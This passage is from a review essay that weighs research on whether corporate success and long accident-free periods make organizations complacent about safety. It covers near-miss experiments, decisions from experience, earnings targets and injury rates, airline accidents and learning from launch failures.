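The evidence that success leads to persistence is stronger. Audia and colleagues cite earlier research with the same result, including studies of 450 California hospitals over 11 years and 67 semiconductor producers over 14. They also say that persistence is usually beneficial because it lets people build skills, raises quality, and makes cause and effect easier to see. In the studies they cite on American railroads, savings and loan associations and liberal arts colleges, persistence hurt after the environment had changed. A manager who sticks with a successful strategy is therefore usually right, but may have no good way of knowing when that is no longer true.

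Success does not always make managers feel secure. Amason and Mooney's *Icarus' Paradox Revisited* (2008) reports a study of 51 chief executives in which those whose companies performed better tended to frame issues as threats rather than opportunities. In a second study, of 45 top management teams, better performance was associated with less thorough decision-making. Defensive executives who make quick decisions do not easily fit the idea that managers relax after success, though the quick decisions might still do harm.

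### What carries over to safety

Accounts of complacency often treat three different responses to success as one. An airline can keep the routes and fares that have made money, drop a maintenance check because the planes have been fine, or open thirty new routes in a year because the last ten did well. Competency traps and the airline study are about repeating what worked, while Miller's builders expand too far. The claim that long safe periods lead to trimmed safety margins is only about responses like dropping the maintenance check.

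Repeating what worked can even protect a safety margin. An airline set in its ways will keep doing the old maintenance check, and if success makes companies change less, it should also make them slower to cut anything. The risk comes when conditions change but the routine doesn't, for example when an airline still uses a check designed for new planes on twenty-year-old ones. The margin then shrinks without anyone deciding to cut it, so a search for cost-cutting decisions would miss the loss.

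Overreaching can also reduce the safety margin if the thirty new routes have to share the old routes' mechanics. But an airline can hire mechanics as it grows, so rapid growth is a reason to check whether there are enough of them, not proof that the margin has gone. Probst and Raisch studied companies in crisis and found that most had grown and changed too quickly, with overly powerful managers and an excessive success culture. They also found that companies with too little growth, change, managerial power and success culture aged early and failed as well.

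Some of the psychology probably applies to safety. A plant manager who has gone ten years without an accident might well become surer of current practice and listen less to critics, as the successful students did. Superstitious learning should also be worse where accidents are rare, because almost every method then looks successful, whereas a bad business strategy normally shows up in the accounts within a few years. Levitt and March say people will leave a competency trap if the alternative is much better, but that depends on their being able to see the difference.

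Levinthal and March add a mechanism that does not depend on overconfidence. When one part of an organization adapts well, other parts face less pressure to adapt. An emergency crew that contains every leak gives the maintenance department less reason to prevent leaks, so the crew gets better with practice while maintenance does not. If the crew is later cut or overwhelmed, the plant has little skill at prevention to fall back on.

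The two theories come closest when a company habitually cuts costs. In the simulation, the students who persisted kept raising their spending at the old pace. Similarly, managers whose company has prospered by finding savings every year may keep looking for more, and once the easy savings are gone they may cut inspections and spare parts. The fine-tuning that Starbuck and Milliken describe would then be the company's most practised skill, and its managers would have little experience of restoring a margin. This is a conjecture, because neither Miller nor Audia and colleagues measured safety margins. If it is right, companies with a long history of successful cost-cutting should trim their margins more than equally profitable companies that grew in other ways. Researchers could check this with ordinary maintenance and staffing records.

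## Experiments on how people act after a run of safe outcomes

Experimenters test whether good outcomes make people bolder or more careful by giving some people a near miss, a string of uneventful trials or some early winnings, then comparing their next decisions with those of people who had a different experience.

### Near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, first tested how people judge a manager after a near miss. Students and NASA employees and contractors read about a manager whose decisions on a space mission led to success, failure, or a near miss in which only luck saved the mission. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed. This resembles the outcome bias in judgments of doctors, except that the near miss was itself a sign that something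 had gone wrong, and participants gave that sign little weight. An organization that rates its managers this way gives them little reason to investigate near misses.

In the second set of experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive it through a dust storm. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone data on failures, and gave some an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. In the version they described to managers in 2011, both groups knew that driving through the storm carried a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels. Three-quarters of the people who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive, compared with 13 percent of the others. The researchers attribute the difference to felt risk, which was lower for people who knew about the near misses even though the calculated risk was the same.

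Part of this boldness could be sensible, because the 40 percent figure might be wrong. If it is exact, surviving earlier storms doesn't make the next one safer. But a rover with a true 40 percent chance of failure in each storm would survive three in a row only 22 percent of the time, so three safe drives are mild evidence that the true risk is lower. Participants who reasoned this way should have lowered their estimate of the risk. They still gave 40 percent, though they may just have been repeating the briefing.

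Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that a near miss can also make people more careful. They studied decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and participants' real experience with such hazards varied. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur (a *resilient* near miss) underestimated the next danger and did less to protect themselves, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened (a *vulnerable* near miss) did more. For example, if a storm leaves your house untouched, you will probably feel safer next time, but you may well board up the windows if you also hear that a tree crushed the car your neighbor had just left.

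People can therefore become acclimatized or grow warier, as Reason expects near-miss reports to make them, depending on which details they notice. The scorched O-rings that engineers examined on the shuttle supported both readings, since the seals had burned but had also held.

Without such details, people seem to find near misses reassuring. The evidence comes from a small group of experiments, many by the same few researchers, and the 2012 study also found the opposite effect, so the American Industrial Hygiene Association's *Interpreting Near Misses* goes too far in calling the research "unequivocal". But it gives a good reason to expect reassurance. Most people have never had a serious accident, so they conclude from their own experience that precautions are unnecessary.

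### Learning about a risk by living with it

Most days in a safe period pass without even a near miss. Psychologists study what people learn from such days by comparing *decisions from description*, in which people read the odds, with *decisions from experience*, in which they find out the odds themselves.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 students at the Technion in Israel to choose between two options. Half read what each option could pay and how likely each result was. The others saw two buttons and could click them as often as they liked to see sample results before making one choice for real money.

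One of the six problems resembles paying for a precaution. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so it is slightly worse. Among students who read the odds, 36 percent gambled, compared with 72 percent of those who had sampled the buttons. The two groups differed in the same direction on all six problems, by an average of 36 percentage points, and five of the six differences were statistically significant. Students who read the odds chose as if rare events were more likely than they were, and those who learned by sampling chose as if rare events were less likely.

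Hertwig and colleagues give two reasons for the second pattern. The first is that people rely on small samples, which usually contain too few rare events. The typical student clicked about 15 times in all, and 78 percent saw the rare event less often than its true odds implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 of the 25 students in the sampling group saw the loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 gambled, compared with 6 of the other 13.

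Suppose a shortcut has a constant 1-in-100 chance of causing an accident each time someone takes it. The probability of no accident in *n* uses is 0.99^*n*.

| Times someone has taken the shortcut | Chance of having seen no accident |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

After 20 uses of the shortcut, about 82 percent of people have seen no accident, so their experience suggests a danger of zero. The other 18 percent have seen at least one, which suggests a danger of 5 percent or more, at least five times the true 1 percent. The average of these estimates is right, but a large majority of people think the shortcut is safer than it is. If avoiding the shortcut costs $1 each time and an accident costs $150, taking it 20 times costs an average of $30, against $20 for avoiding it. But 82 percent of the people who take it come out $20 ahead, so most of them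 will conclude that it saves money.

The second reason is that people give more weight to recent experience. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's clicks into an early half and a late half and predicted the final choice from the average results in each. Predictions from the early half were right for 59 percent of choices, and those from the late half for 75 percent. If people rely on recent events, long experience may not help much. A worker who has taken the shortcut 300 times has almost certainly seen an accident, but if only the last 20 times influence her, there is still an 82 percent chance that all 20 were safe.

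### How well the finding has held up

Barron and Ursino (2013) report in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that people underweight rare events even when their samples are accurate. This addresses an objection, which they credit to Fox and Hadar, that the whole effect might come from luck in sampling, since a person who has seen no accidents in 20 trials doesn't know about them and so isn't ignoring them. Their participants judged the rare events to be more likely than they were, yet chose as if they were less likely. The rover experiment had a similar gap between the risk people could state and the risk they acted on.

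*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) uses the original data from 80 sets of experiments, in which 4,400 people made about 45,000 choices from experience. People who sampled outcomes were on average 9.7 percentage points more likely than those who read the odds to choose as if they underweighted the rare event. The first study, in 2004, found a gap of 36 points, so citing only that result would exaggerate the effect.

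The gap also varied greatly by type of choice. When one option was safe and the other risky, it was about 20 points, and it was larger for rarer events. When both options were risky, it almost vanished. A manager deciding whether to pay for an inspection faces something like the first kind of choice, since the inspection has a known cost and skipping it carries a small chance of a large loss. Choosing between two suppliers whose valves both sometimes fail is closer to the second kind, and these experiments give little reason to expect a bias toward the more dangerous option there.

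Small samples were the largest cause of the gap. When people decided how long to sample, they missed at least one possible result in 36 percent of trials. Part of the gap remained even when experimenters almost eliminated sampling error. The evidence that people give more weight to recent results is weaker, because Wulff and colleagues found this effect only when participants chose when to stop sampling. People may stop once they have seen enough to favor one option, so their last few results would match their choice even if they remembered all the results equally well. The gap shrank as people worked through more problems, but paying them according to their choices made no difference to it.

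People often have both written odds and experience to go on. An engineer may write down the odds for a new procedure when everyone knows the old one from using it. *Is There a Description-Experience Gap in Choices* examines choices in which people read about one option and sample the other. In one experiment, 48 percent of choices by people who only read the odds were consistent with overweighting rare events, compared with 43 percent of choices by people who only sampled. The difference is real but small, and the experiment used problems that Hertwig and colleagues had used in 2004.

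### Precautions people stop taking

Outside the laboratory, people often buy a safety device and then stop using it. In the late 1990s, according to Yechiam, Erev and Barron (2006), most buyers of new cars in Israel paid extra for a radio with a detachable front panel, which made it less attractive to thieves. Within two weeks, most of them had stopped detaching it. If the chance of theft was 5 percent a year, 99.8 percent of owners would have had no theft in two weeks whether or not they detached the panel, so they could have learned almost nothing in that time about whether detaching it was worthwhile.

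Car owners decide once, after hearing about theft, to buy a radio with a detachable panel, which is a decision from description. They then decide several times a day whether to detach the panel. This is a decision from experience, and each time detaching it takes a little effort and brings no visible benefit. Owners may also have stopped out of laziness or forgetfulness, or because they had worked out that detaching the panel wasn't worth the trouble. Nobody randomly assigned them to a safe two weeks, so the radio example is weaker evidence about why people stop than an experiment would be.

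People make a similar switch in laboratory games. When they choose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they start by preferring the certain loss. After fewer than five rounds in which they see the results, most prefer the gamble. Both options lose the same amount on average, so neither preference is a mistake, but a few rounds without the large loss are enough to change which one people choose.

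Aharonov‐Majar, Rajivan and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures*, used a game closer to ordinary work. Participants ran a simulated computer system for 20 periods of 10 trials each. They could pay for an update, priced at 10 points in one version, to eliminate the risk of a security failure that cost 100 points. People who heard that automatic updates existed made fewer manual ones, but the difference disappeared with experience. Information given at the start can therefore matter less over time, which is a problem for companies that rely on safety training for new staff.

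### Gambling with earlier winnings

Gamblers who are ahead sometimes say they are playing with the house's money, meaning the casino's. The economists Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson reported in 1990, from experiments with real money, that earlier gains make people more willing to take risks. Peng, Miao and Xiao (2013), in *Why are gainers more risk seeking*, propose that a loss hurts less when it comes out of previous winnings. A manager might similarly treat a run of successful launches as credit that can absorb one failure. This is only an analogy, because a safe record isn't money and an explosion does harm beyond ending the record.

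Li and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, repeated one of the best-known tests with 504 Americans recruited online. Participants imagined that they had just won $30, then chose between stopping there and a coin flip to gain or lose $9. In the replication, 28 percent took the flip, compared with 70 percent in the original, and Li and Feldman class this result as a failed replication. After an imagined loss of $30, 17 percent took it, compared with 40 percent originally. People were still more willing to gamble after a gain than after a loss, but most refused in both cases.

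Li and Feldman repeated 17 classic problems about how people think about money, and Chambers (2025), in *Mental accounting under the microscope*, counts 11 with support, 3 with mixed results and 3 with none, so this failure to replicate doesn't mean the whole field is unreliable. Li and Feldman committed to their methods before collecting any data, so they could not adjust the analysis to get a preferred result. But they used imaginary winnings, which may be too weak to produce the feeling of playing with someone else's money.

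The wider literature gives more support for a house-money effect. In *The role of mental accounting in risk-taking and spending*, Dan (2025) combined 36 studies and found a low-to-moderate effect. Many such experiments give people unexpected money rather than letting them win it. For example, Ackert, Charupat and colleagues found the effect in a laboratory market where traders began with different amounts of cash.

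The distinction matters for safety because a safe record comes from taking risks that turn out well. Economists at Kiel University separated the two sources with 241 students, who could buy tickets in two rounds of an even-odds lottery. Students who had just received €8 as a gift bought more tickets than students who had earned it by filling in questionnaires. Winning in the first round had no significant effect on ticket purchases in the second, except in one group, where winners and losers alike became more cautious. Other researchers have found the effect with rare outcomes or many rounds of play, so it may need one of those conditions. Launching rockets involves both, so the Kiel result doesn't rule out a similar effect there. Still, the house-money effect is currently the weakest of the three lines of evidence for complacency.

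### Attempts to correct the effect

The most promising correction in these experiments is to make people see how close a near miss came to disaster. It costs little, and in the 2012 study it reversed the usual effect. A company could write incident reports that describe what would have happened if one more thing had gone wrong, rather than recording that the backup worked. The experiments tested decisions people made soon after reading such details, so they don't show what happens after many reports, when readers may have grown used to the alarming wording.

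Giving people accurate odds helps less than one would hope. In the rover game, the participants who drove into the storm knew the odds. Accurate odds should help more when people have never seen the rare event, and many people haven't, since small samples are the largest cause of the gap.

Another approach is to penalize the risky act every time, so that people don't feel a consequence only once in a hundred times. A car that beeps until the driver fastens the seat belt works this way. Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, tested such penalties in a game with one safe option and two risky ones, in which the safe option paid best on average. They charged people for choosing the more attractive risky option. A moderate charge made people safer, but a large one made them less safe, probably because it drove them to the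 uncharged risky option. Similarly, if a plant demands a long form for every skipped inspection, staff may sign off on inspections they haven't done.

### Applying the results to organizations

In the 2004 experiment, each point was worth two cents, so the worst result cost a student 64 cents. A plant manager who skips an inspection risks other people's lives and her own career, and may think much harder. Wulff and colleagues found that payment made no difference, but they compared small payments with none, so their finding is weak evidence about decisions with millions of dollars at stake. The NASA employees and contractors in the manager study are closer to the people who make such decisions, and they rated the manager much as the students did. But they were judging a manager in a written story, with no budget or schedule of their own to protect.

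Organizations can also learn more about rare accidents by pooling their crews' records. Suppose ten crews each take the 1-in-100 shortcut 20 times. About eight crews will see no accident, and if each relies on its own experience, most will think the shortcut is safe. Their combined records cover 200 uses, with an 87 percent chance of at least one accident. Pooling helps less when accidents are rarer. If the danger is 1 in 1,000, all ten crews together have an 82 percent chance of a clean record, the same chance one crew had at 1 in 100. The crews must also be willing to report accidents, and the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA can keep records from being shared.

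Group decisions could also make the bias worse. If eight of ten managers have seen no trouble and the group votes, the two who have seen an accident will be outvoted. Averaging their estimates would be more accurate, because the two high estimates balance the eight low ones. The experiments described here tested individuals, so they don't show which of these happens in a boardroom.

Experience may also make people's caution more accurate. Hertwig and colleagues use the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents who read that figure may worry far more than a doctor who has given hundreds of injections without seeing a seizure. The doctor learned to relax in the same way a worker learns to take a dangerous shortcut, but in this case the learning leads to a better decision. People who rely on written odds tend to overweight rare events, so an inspector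 who has only read about a hazard may demand too large a safety margin.

Experimenters set the failure rate themselves, so these experiments can't show how much a real organization's risk rises when it trims a safety margin. They also don't show whether companies learn from near misses over several years. Airline incident records are a better source for that.

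## Whether firms that beat their financial targets take more risks with safety

Company accounts and accident records cover far more organizations than any experiment. Researchers who combine the two usually ask how managers behave when profits come in above or below a target. If success makes people careless, companies that comfortably beat their financial targets should have more accidents, or break more safety rules, than companies that only just reach them. The test is indirect because a company can be very profitable and have a terrible safety record in the same year.

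### How a company decides that it is doing well

Richard Cyert and James March supplied the idea behind this research in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Managers can't weigh every option, so they settle for results that are good enough. The level that counts as good enough is the *aspiration level*, which managers set from the organization's past results and those of its peers. When results fall short, managers look for changes that might bring them back up, a process called *problemistic search*. They stop looking once they reach the target.

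From the late 1990s, the organizational researcher Henrich Greve estimated companies' performance targets, or aspiration levels, and checked how their behavior changed above and below them. This line of research is called *performance feedback theory*. *Unfinished business* (2023), a review of 205 such studies, reports that Greve found organizations above their targets changed less and launched fewer products.

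The usual formula for a target based on a company's own past is

*A*(t) = *w* × *A*(t−1) + (1 − *w*) × *P*(t−1)

Here *A*(t) is this year's aspiration level, *A*(t−1) is last year's, *P*(t−1) is last year's result, and *w* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that managers give to the old target. Suppose a company aims for an 8 percent return on assets (profit as a percentage of everything it owns) and earns 12 percent. If *w* is 0.6, its next target is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 12 = 9.6 percent.

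| Year | Target | Result | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 12% | +4.0 |
| 2 | 9.6% | 12% | +2.4 |
| 3 | 10.6% | 12% | +1.4 |
| 4 | 11.1% | 11% | −0.1 |

In the fourth year the company earns far more than it originally hoped for but misses its target, because its success has raised the target. A company stays well above its target only if its results keep improving.

The weight also matters. If *w* were 0.9, the fourth-year target would be 9.1 percent and the company would beat it by 1.9 points. Some researchers instead use the average of the previous two years, which would make the target 12 percent and leave the company one point short. Outsiders can't see managers' actual target, so whether researchers count this company as a success depends on the formula they use.

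### Predictions for companies above target

Most versions of the theory predict that companies below their financial targets will take more risks because they need to catch up. The predictions differ for companies above their targets.

Cyert and March expect managers to stop searching for improvements when their firm beats its targets. This could make the firm safer or less safe. Managers who have stopped looking for savings will leave the inspection budget alone, but they may also stop looking for hazards.

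Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people make risky choices, also predicts caution. People feel losses about twice as strongly as gains, and they tend to avoid risks when they are ahead and accept them when they are behind. A manager who is ahead of target should therefore prefer the certain cost of obeying a safety rule to a small chance of a large fine.

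Other researchers expect success to increase risk-taking because it creates *slack*, meaning money, time, stock or capacity beyond what current operations need. Managers can use slack for experiments they couldn't otherwise run, much as some gamblers bet more freely with earlier winnings. But they could also use it to hire more inspectors.

Two other explanations predict that firms above target will take more risks. One is hubris, in which managers who have outdone their rivals believe they can get away with things that others can't. The other is fear that the good results won't last. In the study of 51 chief executives mentioned earlier, those with better-performing companies were more likely to see threats. Volkswagen may be an example. It was large, growing and highly profitable, and it needed to sell diesel cars in the United States to become the world's biggest carmaker. Its engineers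 thought the American emissions rules were nearly impossible to meet, so the company fitted devices that cheated the tests.

Hubris is the closest of these to complacency, but a hubristic manager thinks the company won't get caught, whereas a complacent one thinks the plant is safe. Fear of falling back is a form of production pressure, even in a company that is doing well. If complacency or hubris is the main cause, accidents and violations should become more common as results rise further above target. If production pressure is the main cause, they should be most common when a little extra output or a small saving would decide whether the company reaches its target.

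### What the reviews found

Several teams have combined the results of performance feedback studies. Verver, van Zelst and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship*, used 259 effect sizes from 154 studies and found stronger support for performance feedback theory when researchers measured how much companies searched for solutions than when they measured how much companies changed. Verver and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback*, expanded this to 263 effect sizes from 156 studies and found average effects from −0.106 to 0.055, depending on the type of target, company and response. Kotiloglu, Chen and Lechler (2021), in *Organizational responses to performance feedback*, covered 113 studies and likewise attributed the conflicting results to differences in conditions and in the actions studied.

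For companies above target, the overall effect is close to zero. Blettner, Koliloglu and Lechler, in *Self-Assessment Versus Self-Improvement Motives*, combined 99 studies that compared companies with their peers. The further companies fell below their peers, the more they changed or took risks, but the correlation was only 0.084, accounting for less than 1 percent of the variation. Above the peer target, the correlation was 0.007 and not statistically significant. *Unfinished business* also reports no significant overall effect above target, in line with the earlier reviews.

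Opposing effects can average out to near zero. Blettner and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between performance above target and risk-taking or change could plausibly range from −0.20 to 0.21, depending on the setting. Companies that outperformed similar firms took somewhat fewer risks and made fewer changes (−0.046). Companies that outperformed the leaders of their industry seemed to take more risks and make more changes (0.104), but that figure comes from only three effect sizes and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

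*Unfinished business* also splits the studies of companies above target into those that found more response and those that found less, and reports significant averages of 0.087 and −0.077. We can learn very little from these two averages. If a hundred studies measured only noise, about half would have positive results by chance, and the average of those would be positive.

Most of the studies in these reviews cover topics such as strategy changes, research spending and new products. A company that is cautious about launching products may still be careless with machinery, so the reviews are only weak evidence about safety.

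### British manufacturers that broke safety rules

Wiengarten, Fan and colleagues (2019) tested the theory on safety in *Deviations from aspirational target levels and environmental and safety performance*. They took 187 cases between 2008 and 2012 in which a privately held British manufacturer broke safety or environmental law, and matched each with a firm in the same industry that had similar sales and no breach that year. Of these cases, 157 involved safety and 33 involved the environment, with three counted in both.

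A breach in this study means that a court convicted the firm or its managers, so only serious cases count. In 2017–18, British employers reported about 70,000 accidents to the safety regulator, which issued 11,522 enforcement notices and won convictions against 493 firms. About 2.5 percent of the firms in the study's data had a breach in any year. The study could miss careless firms that were not caught.

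Wiengarten and colleagues compared each firm's return on assets with two targets, its own average over the previous two years and its industry's average. They found that safety breaches became more likely the further a firm was above or below either target. The effect was strongest for firms above the industry average.

Their summary overstates the precision of this result. They report that each extra 0.1 percentage point of return above the industry average raises the likelihood of a breach by about 1.28 percent, but they get this figure by multiplying a probit coefficient by the change in return, which doesn't give a change in probability. For a firm with an even chance of being the convicted member of its pair, the coefficient implies that one extra percentage point raises that chance from 50 to about 55 percent. A return one point further above the firm's own past average would raise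 it to about 53 percent, and a return one point further below either target would raise it to about 54 percent.

By these estimates, a return ten points above the industry average would raise the chance of a breach from 50 to about 90 percent, and returns that high were not unusual in the sample. Yet 103 of the convicted firms were above the industry average, compared with 106 of the matched firms, and 65 firms in each group were above both targets. The simple correlation between a breach and distance above the industry average is 0.00.

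The effect therefore appears only after statistical adjustment. Some adjustment is reasonable because the paired firms differed in wages, number of employees and other ways. But Wiengarten and colleagues calculated one correction term partly from each firm's return on assets, so it overlaps with what they were trying to measure. Giving every pair its own term in a probit model also tends to exaggerate effects, because a pair has only two members. When they used a method better suited to matched pairs, the link for firms above the industry average remained strong, but the link for firms above their own past average was no longer significant (*p* = 0.15).

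Wiengarten and colleagues also tried to determine whether firms above target break safety rules out of hubris or out of fear of falling back. A fearful firm should break the rules only after it has run out of safer ways to improve its results, so slack should make breaches less likely, whereas it should make no difference to a hubristic firm. They ran six tests on firms above target, using spare capacity, labor and stock as measures of slack. Slack made breaches less likely in one test, more likely in another, and had no clear effect in four. They conclude that hubris fits best but concede that their data can't confirm it. Their conclusion rests largely on the tests that found no clear effect, and a small sample or a crude measure can also produce that result. Their measure of spare labor, for example, was sales per employee compared with the industry.

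Among firms below target, those with slack in the form of large inventories were less likely to have a breach, but those with spare capacity were more likely to have one. The researchers guess that a firm in trouble can sell its inventory but may be stuck with the wrong machines.

Company structure also seems to matter. In firms with several sites, breaches became more likely only as results rose above target. The researchers attribute this to managers' ability to blame other sites for poor results and take the credit for good ones. This explanation is specific enough to be worth testing in a larger sample.

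### Companies that only just reach the target

Stock market analysts publish earnings forecasts, which give researchers a target they don't have to estimate. Missing a forecast can be costly. eBay's share price fell 22 percent when it missed the forecast for the fourth quarter of 2004 by one cent a share. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injury rates at companies that met or narrowly beat forecasts with rates at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably.

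UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports higher injury rates at companies that just reached their earnings targets, meaning they met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share. The data cover 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, excluding financial companies and regulated industries, and include more than 35,000 yearly reports from individual workplaces. The median workplace at companies that just reached their targets had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at the others. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the injury rate was still 5 to 15 percent higher.

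In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel report that companies that just reached their earnings target had more injuries when output per employee was higher and when they had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight. They suggest that people worked faster or longer and had less supervision. The link between just reaching the target and injuries was weaker where injuries are harder for managers to overlook, namely in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in insurance, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

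These results fit production pressure much better than complacency. If complacency were the cause, injuries should be at least as high after a comfortable success as after a narrow one, but they were higher after the narrow one. The study doesn't directly test the effects of long success, though. Analysts raise their forecasts when a company does well, so a company that has had ten excellent years might barely meet a very demanding forecast.

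UCLA Anderson Review lists other studies that link financial pressure to injuries. When short sellers, who profit if a share price falls, target a company, its injury rate is about 10 percent higher. Injury records improve in the two years after private equity firms buy public companies and take them off the stock market, though the new owners also want a clean record for when they sell. Companies that barely meet earnings forecasts also release more toxic pollution and are more likely to underpay their workers illegally, so safety may be one of several things managers sacrifice to meet a forecast.

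Analysts themselves don't seem to make companies less safe. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, especially where internal oversight is weak or few workers belong to unions. Managers are also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts are present. Better-run companies may attract more analysts, but the result suggests that analysts, whose forecasts put pressure on companies, can also help monitor safety.

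### Airlines close to their profit target

*Perils and profits* (Madsen, 2013) studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were very close to its goal and became less likely as profits moved away in either direction. The likelihood of an accident was 7 percent lower for each 10 percent deviation from the goal.

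Madsen found that accidents are most likely when a firm is at its target and less likely on either side, which is roughly the opposite of what Wiengarten and colleagues found for breaches. The two studies cover different industries, and Wiengarten and colleagues measure convictions, which require a regulator to act, rather than accidents. Madsen's 915 accidents include minor ones, such as a baggage cart hitting a plane, but the pattern held when he repeated the analysis with 5,829 less serious incidents. Wiengarten and colleagues' British result depends so much on statistical adjustment that Madsen's deserves more weight, at least for airlines.

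Lack of money alone doesn't explain Madsen's pattern either. If it did, the airlines furthest below their goals should have had the most accidents. The earlier study that linked low profits to more airline accidents found something closer to that, and other researchers have found safety getting worse as profits rose. Madsen's explanation is that people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realizing it. A mechanic might hurry a check if a few on-time departures will decide whether the airline meets its target, but has less reason to hurry if the airline is already far above or far below it.

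### What airlines do after a crash

The best evidence for complacency in this literature is about how companies respond to accidents. Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve studied airlines around the world that had a plane damaged beyond repair. Replacing a type of aircraft is expensive because airlines usually sell at a discount and buy at a premium, so one might expect richer airlines to do so more readily.

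INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that, among airlines with better-than-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55 percent after an accident, and those with high profits by 29 percent. Among airlines with worse-than-average records, those with low profits were 50 percent more likely to sell aircraft than those with high profits. An accident thus seems to alarm managers less when the company is doing well financially.

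Gaba and Greve explain this by the threat to an airline's survival. Safety becomes urgent for a struggling airline because it might not survive another crash or a scandal, while a prosperous one can. A prosperous airline may therefore keep the planes because it is confident in its finances, even if it doesn't believe they are safe. Keeping them may also be the right decision, since one crash is usually weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Less profitable airlines were also more inclined to sell when press coverage of their aircraft was bad, which suggests that some sales were meant to protect the airline's reputation. Profitable airlines generally have better safety already, so they may have had less to fix.

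### Profits that come from spending less on safety

High profits and accidents can be linked even if success never changes anyone's behavior. Suppose one of two similar factories has always spent $1 million a year less than the other on guards, training and maintenance. It will probably earn more than its industry's average and have more accidents. A researcher who compares last year's profits with this year's accidents will find that successful companies are less safe, even though the low spending came before the success and was not caused by it.

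Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues studied 100,000 organizations in Oregon over 25 years and found that those providing a safe workplace were significantly less likely to survive (*Safe work protocols can increase the likelihood the business will fail*, 2020). Anthony Veltri, one of the researchers, explains that as slack shrinks and workload grows, productivity rises and so does the chance that workers get hurt. An employer may also conclude that the fines cost less than compliance. The researchers found that inspections had only a short-term effect on safety.

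The Oregon result does not seem to hold for American nuclear plants, where those with more major violations produced less power. A regulator can keep a nuclear plant under close watch for years, which makes poor safety expensive in a way it may never be for a small workshop. The Oregon result is therefore a poor guide to industries where one accident can close the business. Where it does apply, it suggests that firms take risks with safety because of cost pressure rather than complacency.

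Comparing each company with its own past would remove much of this problem, since a factory that has always underspent won't look unusually successful by its own standards. When Wiengarten and colleagues made that comparison in the British study, the link between success and breaches was about half as strong.

None of these studies of profit targets measured whether managers had a safe record to be complacent about. BP, which Wiengarten and colleagues use as an example of hubris, had financial success without a safe record. It was highly profitable in the decade before its Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, and they quote a description of it as possibly "fooled by their success". But it had already had a fatal refinery fire in 2005 and other deadly accidents, so any false comfort came from its profits. To test whether long safe periods make companies complacent, researchers have to study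 what companies do after they beat a target for accidents rather than profits.

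## What accident records show after good safety years

If periods with few accidents make companies careless, companies should spend less on inspection, testing or training after good safety years, and then have more accidents. Researchers have looked for parts of this pattern among railroads, rocket launch organizations, drug companies, nuclear plants and airlines.

### Whether companies learn less while their record is good

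Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, studied the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They treated a railroad's aspiration level as a target accident rate rather than a target profit. When a railroad's accident rate was far from its target, the railroad benefited less from its own operating and accident experience and more from that of other railroads.

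The result covers railroads with far more accidents than they aimed for as well as those with far fewer, and it concerns where they learned their lessons, so it does not show that safe railroads became careless. A railroad that studies its competitors' derailments after an unusually good year is still working on safety. In a later chapter, *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum list four ways for a railroad to learn from accidents. It can analyze its own, copy how other railroads responded to theirs, adopt the recommendations of outside investigators, or follow rules that regulators write after studying the whole industry. Outside investigators and regulators can continue their work even when one railroad has had a quiet year.

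Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) compared learning from success with learning from failure in orbital rocket launches. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they used more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. Madsen and Desai also estimated that after a year, organizations retained 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure but only 34 percent of what they had learned from a success. At those rates, after three years they would retain about 70 percent of the knowledge from a failure and 4 percent from a success. An organization with a long run of successes would then have little retained knowledge to draw on, even if nobody had become complacent.

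### A method that finds learning in random numbers

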